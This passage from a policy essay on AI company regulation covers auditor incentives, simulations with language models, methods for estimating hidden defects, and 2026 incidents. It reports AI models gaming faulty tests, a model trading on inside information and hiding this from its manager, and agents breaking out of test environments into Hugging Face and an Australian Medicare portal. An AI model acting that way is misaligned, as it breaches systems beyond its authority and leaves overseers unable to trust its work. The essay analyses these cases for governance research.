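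Taking money back also gives an auditor a reason to keep quiet about defects it missed. If it discovers this year that it missed one last year, reporting it could cost the auditor last year's payment. An auditor could therefore need its own version of protected self-reporting. Bova and colleagues don't model collusion between auditors and firms, but they warn that a developer racing for a large prize might be able to offer an auditor more than the government does.

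Bova and colleagues also tried penalising auditors when an AI disaster followed a missed violation. A high enough penalty drove incapable auditors out of the market except where risks were very low. They warn that capable auditors might also leave if they expected large fines for misses they couldn't have prevented.

### How good the auditors have to be

In the simulations, a detection rate of about 60% gives the best results, because firms then become careful at roughly the level of risk where doing so makes them jointly better off. Careless firms persist in the dilemma zone if the rate is much lower, while low-risk projects slow down if it is much higher. The best rate also depends on the penalty, since a harsher penalty can make up for weaker detection. Barring unsafe firms from the market would have the greatest effect, but Bova and colleagues doubt that governments could do this to powerful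 companies. They point out that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it once faced legal action for anti-competitive behaviour.

The 60% figure depends on which projects count as harmless, so it is not a target for real auditors. In an example about language models, Bova and colleagues suppose that the risk of disaster is around 50% and that ignoring safety makes development four times as fast. In their model, most audits then count as over-regulation, because with that speed advantage, being careful makes the firms jointly better off only when the risk is above 75%. Few people outside the companies would accept a 50% risk of disaster to get a product sooner. When the researchers add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of having the technology early, over-regulation is largely no longer a concern, and higher detection rates and larger payments become worthwhile.

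The same issue affects their comparison with a government inspectorate. If government inspectors also caught 60% of unsafe firms, they would eliminate carelessness throughout the dilemma zone, which private auditors don't. Bova and colleagues still prefer private auditors because they stop investing where they can't deter firms, and so leave low-risk projects alone. But this is an advantage only if the carelessness of the firms they can't deter is harmless.

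With 10 AI firms instead of 50, chance has more influence on which strategy spreads, and the vigilant payment becomes less effective. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 changed nothing, but the model leaves out competition between auditors, and Bova and colleagues expect that including it would make a small auditing industry perform worse. They also accept that the largest AI companies may plan ahead more than they imitate. These limits matter because the industry has only a handful of leading developers and very few qualified auditors.

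### Clear rules and firms near the limit

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) gives firms more options than being safe or unsafe. In its agent-based simulation, 80 firms choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Some strategies keep a firm just inside the limit, and another uses loopholes. Firms learn by trial and error, favouring whatever has paid well in similar situations, and also copy profitable competitors.

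He wanted to know what happens when regulators write rules precisely enough for a computer to apply. Such rules help honest firms understand what they must do, but they also show every firm exactly how much it can get away with. He compared five regimes, simulating each 30 times, for 240 periods each time. The table shows averages over the last 30% of each run.

| Regime | Firms just inside the limit | Firms over the limit | Firms facing intervention | Consumer harm (index) |
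|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous rules that never change | 36.7% | 22.3% | 4.6% | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable rules that never change | 41.1% | 27.1% | 4.1% | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable rules, updated after problems | 40.9% | 22.4% | 5.8% | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable rules, regulator learns by trial and error | 38.2% | 18.5% | 8.8% | 0.183 |
| Machine-readable rules with measures against gaming | 38.0% | 21.1% | 9.8% | 0.177 |

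Making the rules machine-readable led more firms to settle just inside the limit and more to cross it. But the regulator intervened slightly less often, so anyone judging by interventions would have thought compliance had improved. The measures against gaming then reduced violations but more than doubled interventions, so compliance would have seemed to worsen. Both mistakes can be detected only because the simulation records what every firm did.

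An AI standard could have the same weakness. If it allowed 10 failures in 500 attempts, the invented firm might fix just enough to get from 12 to 10. A vaguer standard would give the firm a less precise target, but would also make violations harder for an auditor to prove. In He's results, machine-readable rules with measures against gaming did about as much harm as ambiguous rules without such measures.

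Those measures were randomised audit margins, which make the regulator's attention to firms near the limit less predictable, and an outcome check, which triggers a review when a firm seems to be causing harm. The average chance of an audit stayed the same. He then removed each measure in a smaller set of 12 runs. Without the randomised margins, the share of firms just inside the limit rose only from 38.3% to 38.9%, and harm from 0.177 to 0.179. Without the outcome check, harm rose to 0.197. When he dropped both measures and raised the chance of an audit from 12% to 16%, harm was 0.196.

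The small effect of randomisation isn't evidence against surprise inspections of AI firms, because the firms in He's simulation already faced audits by chance. They had no published date to prepare for, unlike the polluters who knew when the EPA's monitors would be running. The outcome check may be less useful for AI because it relies on early signs of harm, even noisy and delayed ones, and a dangerous model might give no sign until someone used it in a serious attack.

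The results also depend on what counts as near the limit. With a wider band, the gap between machine-readable and ambiguous rules shrank from 4.5 percentage points to 1.2, and the measures against gaming no longer reduced clustering. According to the paper, this is because a wide band includes firms that are complying comfortably. The study is a single-author preprint that uses invented data and isn't about AI companies. Its statistical tests show that the differences are larger than chance variation between runs, but they don't test whether real firms would behave this way.

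### What the simulated firms could not do

Real firms can respond to regulation in many more ways than the simulated firms could. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) suggests, by argument rather than simulation, that they may move an activity to another organisation or country, pass risks on to their users, or replace a regulated practice with a less visible one. The table lists the responses that the simulations above left out and the predictions they therefore couldn't produce.

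| Could a firm… | Race models with sanctions, rewards or commitments | Auditor model | Rule-gaming model | Prediction the models could not produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to conceal a defect? | No | No | No, but it could use loopholes | Higher penalties lead to better hiding |
| Avoid learning about a defect by skipping tests? | No | No | No | A duty to report leads to less testing |
| Choose a release date? | No, only a speed | No, only a speed | No | Firms hurry to release before an audit rule begins |
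| Face reports from its own employees? | No | No | No | Bounties lead firms to repair defects, or to tell fewer staff |
| Earn fewer audits with a good record? | No, but careful firms could gain speed | No | No | Firms behave to regain trusted status, then cheat |

Tests in the race models produce no information that a firm could report, hide or use to make repairs. A careless firm in these models may well be skipping tests, but it gains no separate advantage from strategic ignorance.

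The omissions could skew the results in either direction. Leaving out concealment may make penalties look more effective than they are, while leaving out employees who report may make detection look harder than it is. The firms also have no chance to come forward in return for a smaller penalty.

More recent models also include people outside the firms. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users decide whether to rely on a developer or check what it does, and developers face a penalty for releasing unsafe systems. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) includes commentators who can investigate developers and monitor regulators. In both models, developers still choose between making a safe system and an unsafe one.

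Bounties fail in the auditor model because some firms have the extra option of behaving well only when a capable auditor is watching. An option to conceal violations could do similar damage to the vigilant payment. Suppose a careless firm could cut a capable auditor's detection rate from 60% to 20% by spending 1 unit, the same as safety precautions cost. In the main example, with a 60% risk of disaster, Bova and colleagues' payoffs would then favour carelessness even under a capable auditor. The auditor would miss so many violations that it would almost always have to return its payment, so it would do better to stop investing in detection.

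## What simulations with language models and human players show

The firms in the rule-following simulations couldn't hide a defect or skip a test, because nobody had programmed those options. A language model can play a company without a complete list of moves. The researcher describes the situation in words, including details such as a failed test, a coming audit and a rival's launch date, and the model writes what the company does next. It might suggest something the researcher hadn't thought of, such as releasing the product to a few trusted customers first.

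The drawback is that it is hard to know why a language model made a choice. In an evolutionary simulation, a formula determines how likely one firm is to copy another. A language model might repair a defect because the penalty makes repair cheaper than leaving it, because its developer trained it to act responsibly, or because the prompt described the company as cautious. Real managers answer to bosses and could lose their jobs and the value of their shares if their company went bankrupt, while a model loses nothing if its imaginary company does. The model's choices are useful evidence about firms only if it responds to incentives roughly as firms do.

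### Developers, regulators and users

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had large language models (LLMs) play a developer, a regulator and a user. The developer decides whether to comply with safety rules, the regulator whether to enforce them, and the user whether to trust the product. A product that the user adopts earns the developer 4 units. Complying costs 0.5, and a strict regulator always catches a developer that doesn't comply, which costs it 1.5. If the user trusts the product, the developer therefore earns:

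| | Strict regulator | Lenient regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Developer doesn't comply | 2.5 | 4 |

The developer gains from complying only if the regulator is strict. Being strict lowers the regulator's payoff by at least 0.5, and the regulator earns a reward only for catching an unsafe developer. Once developers comply, the regulator therefore gains by relaxing, a weakness that auditor bounties share. Game theory usually predicts that users will trust the product, developers will ignore the rules and regulators will let them.

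OpenAI's GPT-4o played differently. As a user, it mostly refused to trust the product. As a regulator, it was strict more often than the theory predicts, especially when the reward for catching developers was high. As a developer, it complied only sometimes. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's choices reflected both the payoffs and patterns in its training data, in which the public is wary of AI, governments are trying out new rules, and some companies are more careful than others. If so, those choices are weaker evidence of how a company would respond to these incentives.

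In a second version of the game, users know the regulator's reputation and trust the product only if the regulator is strict. A lenient regulator then earns nothing, so when enforcement is cheap, the payoffs favour strict regulation and compliance. With GPT-4o, this change led to more trust, stricter regulation and safer development, but with Mistral Large, trust was low. A government using this experiment to decide whether to publish regulators' records would therefore reach different conclusions depending on the model. The paper's general conclusion that conditional trust tends to encourage careless developers and regulators fits poorly with its GPT-4o results.

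*Media and responsible AI governance* used the same two models and added a fourth player, a commentator who can investigate or just guess. An investigation costs *c* and always leads to a correct recommendation, which earns *b*. A guess is wrong with probability *q*, and a wrong recommendation costs *w*. If users follow the recommendation, investigating pays when

*c* < *q*(*b* + *w*).

A commentator whose guesses are usually right therefore has little reason to investigate.

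The payoffs also depend on whom the commentator investigates. If it exposes unsafe developers, users avoid their products whatever the regulator does, so the regulator gains nothing by being strict. If it exposes lenient regulators, users stop adopting the products those regulators oversee. This gives a regulator a reason to be strict, provided that its benefit from adoption exceeds the cost of enforcement. The paper reports that effective regulation and safe development emerge under some conditions in both the mathematical analysis and the language-model games. It concludes that these outcomes depend on managing the incentives and costs of good commentary.

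Both studies make little use of what language models could add. Each player picks one of two options and can't talk to the others, and a single model plays every part. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Mistral Large and might play differently.

### Six AI companies over 40 months

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a much larger simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Six AI companies compete for customers and funding over 40 rounds, each representing a month. Language models make some decisions, and fixed rules determine the rest.

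| Participant | What it decides | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| 6 AI companies | How to divide the budget between research, safety and product; which benchmarks to prioritise | Language model |
| 1 regulator | Whether to issue advice, require disclosure, order an audit, impose a sanction or do nothing | Language model |
| 4 types of funder | Which companies to fund | Language model |
| 51 consumer segments | Which company's system to use | Fixed rules |
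| 1 media outlet | Which events to cover | Fixed rules |
| 1 evaluator | Which benchmarks to introduce and when | Fixed rules in the standard version |

A benchmark is a standard test whose scores let people compare AI systems. In the simulation, fixed rules determine how fast each system improves, how it scores on benchmarks and when something goes wrong. A second version also replaces the language models with rules, so the researchers can check whether the models change the result.

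The companies have invented names so that a model can't rely on information about real ones. But the prompts borrow from real companies' public statements. One describes a lab that builds frontier models because safety problems emerge at scale, and a model could easily identify that lab as Anthropic. In the main runs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played that lab, its five rivals, the funders and the regulator.

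The companies also have limited freedom. Each month, the model picks one of five spending options for each part of the budget, from much less to much more, and gives a reason. It can't delay a release, skip a safety test or keep an incident quiet. The media, customers, funders and regulator can all respond to any incident, so the chance of detection is effectively 100%.

### Do hidden tests give a truer score?

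Companies can prepare for a published benchmark, so its score may exaggerate how useful a system is. An evaluator could respond by keeping the questions secret. Dave and colleagues tested this by comparing each benchmark's score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it most closely matched.

When all 13 benchmarks were hidden instead of public, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on 10 of them but widened on the other three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The hidden versions tested a slightly different mix of skills, and on these three the new mix gave more credit for skills the companies were already good at.

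Suppose a system scores 50 for medical knowledge and 80 for reasoning. On a public medical test that weights knowledge at 75% and reasoning at 25%, it scores 57.5. If the hidden version weights them at 60% and 40%, its score rises to 62, although the system is no better for doctors.

This matters for audits because keeping the questions secret is a common way to stop firms from preparing for a known test. An auditor who writes new questions about cyberattacks could accidentally test general programming skill instead, and a firm might then pass or fail for the wrong reason. Checking the hidden questions against the standard they are meant to test would reduce that risk.

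The researchers ran several checks on this result:

- They hid the benchmarks but kept the mix of skills the same. The stable pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in only 40% to 70% of runs.
- They compared 10 runs per condition using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 50 runs using fixed rules. The two versions agreed on the direction of the change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks.
- They repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with three runs per condition for each.
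- They applied the hidden scoring to the companies' skills at the end of the run, which gave the right direction for all 13 benchmarks. Using the companies' starting skills gave the wrong direction for three, so the companies' investments during the run mattered.

These checks make it unlikely that the result is specific to one model. But both versions use the same scoring system, and in the rule-following runs the change in scoring accounts for 93% to 96% of the effect. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a language model plays a company realistically. The result also depends on the starting assumptions. When the simulation began with a benchmark of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-following runs.

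The choice of player did seem to matter when the researchers let companies pay the evaluator for extra attempts at a benchmark and early access to it. In a small comparison between companies run by language models and companies run by fixed rules, these payments raised market concentration in one case and lowered it in the other. There is no real industry to compare against, so it is unclear which result is right.

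Dave and colleagues call the simulation a "hypothesis generator" and say that it does not predict any real market. They place their evidence at the lower levels of a standard hierarchy, whose top level requires successfully predicting new real-world data.

### The audit experiment that nobody has run

The regulator in this simulation can order an audit, but the results don't show whether audits deter anyone. An audit slows the company's research by 15% for three months and can't stop a release. The program also doesn't tell a model-run company that the regulator has acted. The company can only notice the effects, so the threat of an audit can't influence its plans. The rule-following companies do learn of interventions and respond by moving up to 6% of their budget from research to safety.

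Sanctions have a similar problem. While a company is under sanction, the program automatically cuts its chance of an incident by a quarter, so a finding that sanctions reduced incidents would mostly reflect that rule.

Dave and colleagues propose, but haven't run, an experiment closer to the regime. A company would promise to spend a certain amount on safety, and the regulator would check some months later and penalise a broken promise. The company could promise too much, too little or an amount it intended to spend. They also suggest requiring companies to disclose their research budgets or internal test results, to see whether they would change their behaviour or just present it better.

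Even the audit experiment would test only whether companies spend what they promised on safety. A company can spend 30% of its budget on safety and still release a model it knows is defective. To test the regime, the simulation would need defects that only the company knows about and can hide.

### Do language models respond to fines as people do?

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how twelve language models respond to a rule and a fine. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant, instructed to watch costs and delivery times. A new regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

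When the prompt stated the rule firmly and mentioned no fine, the models complied 98% of the time on average. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, average compliance fell to 84%. The models differed greatly, as these four show.

| Model | Firm rule, no fine mentioned | Firm rule, small and unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
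| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |

Okamoto and colleagues write that information about the penalty reduced compliance across all the models, but in this comparison compliance fell in seven models and stayed the same in five. They compare the fall to a result from Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres. When the centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price for extra childcare.

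A simpler possible explanation is that telling a model about the fine shows it that enforcement is weak. The fine equals the $2,400 saved by using the uncertified supplier, so the expected fine is less than the saving unless an audit is certain. A model that isn't told this might assume that breaking the law has serious consequences. A company that considered only money would respond to the information in the same way. This explanation doesn't work for the parents at the daycare centres, who already knew that lateness cost them nothing.

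Some models didn't act like companies trying to save money either. In another test, certification was optional, but an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Paying for certification was clearly cheaper on average, yet Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time, while four other models always did. The word "optional" in the prompt seems to have affected its choices more than the fine did. A researcher who used Gemini 3 Flash to choose a penalty for AI companies could be measuring the effect of the law's wording rather than the penalty.

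Across all conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% for one model to 89.5% for another. Neither standard safety benchmarks nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply. Many models also broke the rule when a manager authorised doing so, an employee pressed them, or they were told what had happened to another company's assistant. Employees face such pressures too, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would break the rule as often.

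The models were also surprisingly open about what they did, mentioning the rule in their stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. An auditor could find most of these violations by reading the records, which would be much harder at a company that was trying to hide them. But in earlier work that Okamoto and colleagues describe, GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure to perform, traded illegally on inside information, and hid its reasons from its manager. The amount of concealment in a simulation might therefore depend heavily on the role the model is given.

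### Do they report a defect when they can?

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) studied whether models report a defect or work around it. Eight models had to write programs that automatic tests would check. The tests for nine of the tasks were faulty, so a correct program could fail. A model could keep trying or cheat by passing the test without properly solving the task.

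Gomez tested all eight models under four conditions: with a channel for reporting faults to an independent authority, with a written policy against cheating, with both, and with neither. Each condition had 360 attempts.

| Condition | Attempts that involved cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting channel | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

If the channel and the policy had worked independently, each reducing cheating by its own proportion, the rate with both would have been about 6.2%. The actual rate was close to that, so neither seems to strengthen the other much. With both in place, six of the eight models stopped cheating completely, and the models solved about as many problems as before. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more when it had only the channel or only the policy.

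Outsiders could also learn of the fault in a larger share of attempts through the channel than through monitoring the models' visible reasoning and code comments, a difference of 10.1 percentage points. The channel's reports were more accurate, at 99.4% compared with 85.8% for monitoring.

This looks encouraging for reporting bounties and protected self-reporting, but the models had much less to lose than an employee. Nobody could fire them, cancel their shares or shun them. Reporting also gave the model an honest way out of a task that the faulty test had made almost impossible. By contrast, an engineer at the invented firm who reported the 12 failures would give their own team six more weeks of work and make it miss its launch date. The models received no reward for reporting, so the experiment can't show how a bounty would affect them.

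The results are more directly relevant to AI companies that use models as workers. Gomez links them to a 2026 OpenAI security evaluation in which AI agents looked for ways around impossible tasks and ended up breaking into another company's systems. OpenAI's review listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes. A reporting channel might provide that exit, but Gomez warns that nine programming problems are too few to be confident that the effect would extend to other kinds of defect.

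### When reputation is the only discipline

Trusted status depends partly on firms caring about their record. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a good record keeps sellers honest when GPT-4o plays both sellers and buyers. Sellers know whether their goods are high or low quality, but buyers find out only after paying. Buyers then rate the seller, and later buyers see the ratings after a delay.

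With ratings alone, sellers misrepresented their goods, but they did so less when they could back a claim with a deposit that a buyer could win by proving the claim false. The deterrence condition for audits applies here too, with buyers acting as the auditors. Suppose a high-quality product sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, while a low-quality one costs $2. A seller earns $4 by being honest and $8 by selling the low-quality product as high-quality, so a deposit above $4 makes honesty more profitable if every deceived buyer challenges the claim. If only half do, the deposit has to exceed $8.

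Lei and colleagues are somewhat reassured by an earlier experiment that found the same pattern with human buyers, but language models played the sellers in that experiment too. The agreement suggests that replacing human buyers with models doesn't change the pattern, but it is little evidence of whether human sellers would cheat as much as GPT-4o did. On eBay, negative feedback about real sellers rises by 44% before they leave the site, so sellers may do less to protect a good record once they no longer need it.

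A deposit would be harder to use for AI models, because customers may use a defective model for months without noticing. An auditor or researcher would have to make the challenge instead.

### People playing AI companies

Human players can also invent responses, and they know more than a language model does about working for a boss. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams of people represent governments and AI companies racing to develop very powerful systems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

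Companies in the game often emphasised safety to governments but gave it a low priority internally. Players found this way of satisfying a regulator without the designers listing it as an option, which makes the game more informative than a simulation in which companies can only be safe or unsafe. Government policy was slow and usually reactive. Cooperation was difficult, and governments generally had to impose it. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety.

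The evidence is what three facilitators remembered when an independent specialist questioned them using a structured method. The facilitators didn't report how many companies misled their governments or how often. They had designed the game around a race and wanted it to make players more aware of catastrophic risks, so the players' racing isn't independent evidence that real companies will race. No one ran otherwise identical sets of games with and without audits or reporting bounties.

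### Why a few games can't measure a policy

In another 2026 project, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models each played the company that developed them. The program recorded their reasoning, messages and actions, and panels of language models scored the results. The designers ran the game dozens of times, but each game lasted only three simulated years. Companies could buy computing power, invest, lobby or try to influence opinion, but they couldn't test a product or hide a defect, and they faced no audits. They were also always truthful with each other about their actions. The models accumulated more resources when the scoring gave resources more weight and held back when it gave good behaviour more weight, so the designers' choice of scoring determined much of the result.

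A game with realistic choices can still turn out very differently each time. In 50 of Dave and colleagues' runs, one company's final market share ranged from 7% to 81%, depending largely on when it had its first critical incident. In one run they describe in detail, the leading company lost 36 percentage points of market share in a month after such an incident. The regulator ordered an audit five months later, and the company eventually recovered to about 68%. We can't tell from this run alone whether the audit caused the recovery, because we don't know what would have happened without it.

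Repeating the game with and without the policy reduces this problem. Suppose audits cut the share of games with an unsafe release from 50% to 30%. With ten games of each kind, the audited games still have about a one-in-four chance of looking no safer than the others. A researcher would need roughly 90 games of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running that many games is hard with human players but fairly easy with language models.

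More runs remove only the effects of chance, though. A thousand games played by Mistral Large would give a precise estimate of its behaviour under an audit rule, but GPT-4o might still do the opposite. A researcher would also need to vary the model and the wording of the prompt, and to compare the players with companies whose behaviour is already known. For example, the same models could play the role of the Gujarat factories before and after the state changed who paid the auditors. The models' training data might include that experiment, so the researcher would need to disguise it or use results published after their training ended.

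## How to tell fewer defects from better-hidden ones

A regulator of real companies sees only the defects that somebody finds and reports. But if two groups look for defects separately, the regulator can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many both groups missed.

### Estimating the defects that nobody reported

Suppose that, in the year before the regime, auditors find 20 defects in released models and employees report 15. Ten defects are on both lists, so the regulator knows of 25 different ones. Employees reported 10 of the auditors' 20, or half. If they were just as likely to report the defects that auditors missed, their 15 reports are half of all the defects, and there are 30 in total. In general, if the two groups find *a* and *b* defects and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

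*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

In the year after the regime begins, auditors find 10 defects, employees report 8, and only 2 are on both lists.

| | Auditors | Employees | On both lists | Different defects known | Estimated total | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 30 | 83% |
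| After | 10 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 40 | 40% |

Known defects have fallen by more than a third, but the estimated total has risen by a third. This suggests that firms are releasing more defects and hiding them better, although the fall in known defects alone would look like deterrence.

These numbers are too small to prove that defects increased. One more defect on both lists in the second year would lower the estimate to about 27, and one fewer would raise it to 80. A standard correction for small counts adds one to each of the three figures and subtracts one from the result. It gives about 30 defects before the regime and 32 after, with a margin of error of more than 20 either way on the second figure. The regulator could conclude only that the fall in reports was not good evidence of a fall in defects.

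### When the two groups find the same things

The formula works only if employees are as likely to report the defects auditors find as the ones auditors miss. Suppose there are 40 defects in the second year. Employees report a fifth of them, so they should report about 2 of the auditors' 10. But some defects are easier to notice, and both groups will tend to find those. If the lists had 4 defects in common, the estimate would be 20, half the true number. The regulator would then think the regime had cut defects from 30 to 20.

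A reporting bounty could instead make the estimate too high. The SEC rewards only original information. Under the same rule, an AI company's employees would have little reason to report a defect that auditors had already found. If that reduced the overlap to 1, the estimate would double to 80 even though firms had released no more defects. The regulator could prevent this by paying for duplicate reports and keeping each group's findings from the other until both had reported.

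The regulator would also have to decide when two reports describe the same defect. An auditor and an engineer might get past the same safeguard with different prompts. If the regulator counts these as two defects, the overlap between their reports shrinks and the estimated number of defects grows.

The method can't count defects that neither group has any chance of finding. If firms release 100 defects and hide 60 of them that well, it will estimate 40, even if it works perfectly on the rest. It can show that firms have made defects harder to find, but not that they have made some impossible to find.

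Outside researchers can help as a third source. They attack the product itself, so a firm can't stop them by restricting access to its records. With three sources, the regulator can make three estimates, one from each pair. If two come out near 30 and the other at 70, at least one pair isn't independent. Even if all three agree, the sources could share a blind spot.

### Estimating violations and detection together

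A regulator with only one source can use a method that Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, introduced. It has two equations. One gives the chance *V* that a firm breaks the rules, which might depend on how soon a rival will launch. The other gives the chance *D* that an inspector finds an existing violation, which might depend on the inspector's experience. An inspection then finds a violation with probability *V* × *D* and finds nothing with probability

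1 − *V* × *D*.

The firms where inspectors found no violation include both honest firms and successful cheats. The researcher looks for the pair of equations that best fits the whole record of inspections. Economists have applied this approach to American tax returns, where some examiners find more evasion than others.

To separate the two probabilities convincingly, the researcher needs something that affects detection but not violations, such as the random assignment of auditors to models. Suppose auditor A finds defects in 30% of the models it examines and auditor B in 20%. Because the models were assigned at random, both auditors should have seen about the same share of defective ones, so A must be better at finding defects.

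If the regime then halved the share of defective models, A's rate would fall to 15% and B's to 10%. If A's rate fell only to 24% and B's to 8%, fewer defects couldn't be the whole explanation, because that would have reduced both rates in the same proportion. Firms might have learned to hide defects from B, the weaker auditor. But if they learned to hide defects equally well from both, the rates could again be 15% and 10%, the same as if deterrence had halved the share of defective models.

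The original rates also have more than one explanation. Half the models might be defective, with A catching 60% of them and B 40%. Or 40% might be defective, with A catching 75% and B 50%. In Feinstein's method, the choice between such explanations depends partly on the mathematical form assumed for the two equations, so a different assumption can give a different answer. The basic version also assumes that inspectors never report a violation that isn't there, but some AI auditors will report defects in sound models.

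### Unnoticed, late and withheld: the incidents of 2026

An estimate of unreported defects doesn't show why firms failed to report them. A firm may have missed a problem, reported it late, or knowingly withheld it. Several incidents in 2026 help to distinguish these cases. In each, AI models got into other organisations' computer systems during training or testing, so they are evidence about reporting rather than about rushed releases.

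| Incident | Happened | Company identified it | Company told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three breaches by Anthropic models | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
| A fourth breach by an Anthropic model | January | August | Date not published |
| OpenAI model enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed for months. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began checking its own records two days later. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three breaches within a day. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

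That search didn't cover every relevant record. In August, Anthropic found the fourth breach while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four breaches and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four known breaches is a weak test of a search. A search that missed a fifth of all breaches would still find all four 41% of the time.

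A regulator should record when each incident happened as well as when someone found it. Anthropic's breaches began in January, but all of them came to light in July and August, after another company's disclosure prompted a search. They would look like a sudden outbreak that summer if counted by date of discovery.

OpenAI was late to report the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI model researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs, but didn't email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. The breach went unnoticed for up to 54 days, and OpenAI knew about it for at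 least 29 days before telling the agency.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

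The 29 days don't show that OpenAI tried to conceal the breach. It may have spent them checking its findings, working out whom to tell, or debating whether to tell anyone, and the dates would be the same in each case. It also came forward when nobody in Australia had noticed. A fixed deadline would make the firm's motive less important. Measured against California's 15-day limit for critical safety incidents, for example, OpenAI's email was two weeks late whatever the reason. (Whether the access would count as critical under that law is a separate question.)

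Some of the later delay was on the Australian side. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. In the meantime, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. So the date the public learns of an incident is a poor guide to when the company reported it.

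A report can also be incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By late September, a company statement relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. Anthropic first described its breaches as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, but later said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. A regulator that sets a short deadline should therefore expect a rough first report and require a fuller one later.

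The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the internet. The attack came in July, and OpenAI has accepted that early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Some employees had seen a warning sign, but that doesn't mean anyone foresaw the attack or decided to hide it. To establish what the company knew, an investigator would have to find out which employees knew of the sign and whether they understood it.

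None of these incidents is known to be a case of withholding. Proving withholding would require evidence that a company knew about a problem it had a duty to report and chose not to report it. These incidents also can't show how common withholding is, because a company that successfully hid a breach wouldn't be on the list. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about such failures only because the companies disclosed them. That fairly describes Anthropic's breaches, but Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity. Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for the licensed verifiers that the article recommends.

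METR's investigation of Anthropic's breaches could provide better evidence. Under the agreement, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks.

### A simulation that could separate the predictions

A simulation could record every defect, who knew about it and whom they told. Dave and colleagues' simulation already separates information that everyone can see, information private to one company, and the true state of affairs, which no player can see. A simulation of the regime could add a rule that when a firm runs a test, only that firm learns of any defect the test finds. Researchers could then distinguish defects the firm had never looked for from those it had found and hidden.

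In each run, six firms would compete over several releases. The program would decide at random whether each new model had a serious defect. Each firm would choose how much to test its model, whether to repair it, when to release it, and what to tell auditors and the regulator. Other players would be employees who knew the test results and could report them. The program should end each run at a random time, because a firm that knew which release was its last would have no reason to protect its trusted status.

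The researcher would switch audits, reporting bounties and trusted status on or off separately, which gives eight combinations. Each combination would need four versions, or arms, with concealment allowed or barred and skipped testing allowed or barred, making 32 arms in all. The program would bar concealment by showing firms' test results to auditors and the regulator, and would bar skipped testing by running the required tests automatically.

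Half of the combinations have no audits, so trusted status must bring some other benefit there, such as a lower penalty. In every arm, customers should also have a small chance of discovering a defect, because otherwise a firm without audits or bounties would face no risk.

The program would record the true number of defects at release, the release date, the tests run, and the defects a firm knew about but didn't disclose. The table shows what deterrence, concealment and strategic ignorance would each look like once the regime was switched on.

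| Measure | Deterrence | Concealment | Strategic ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
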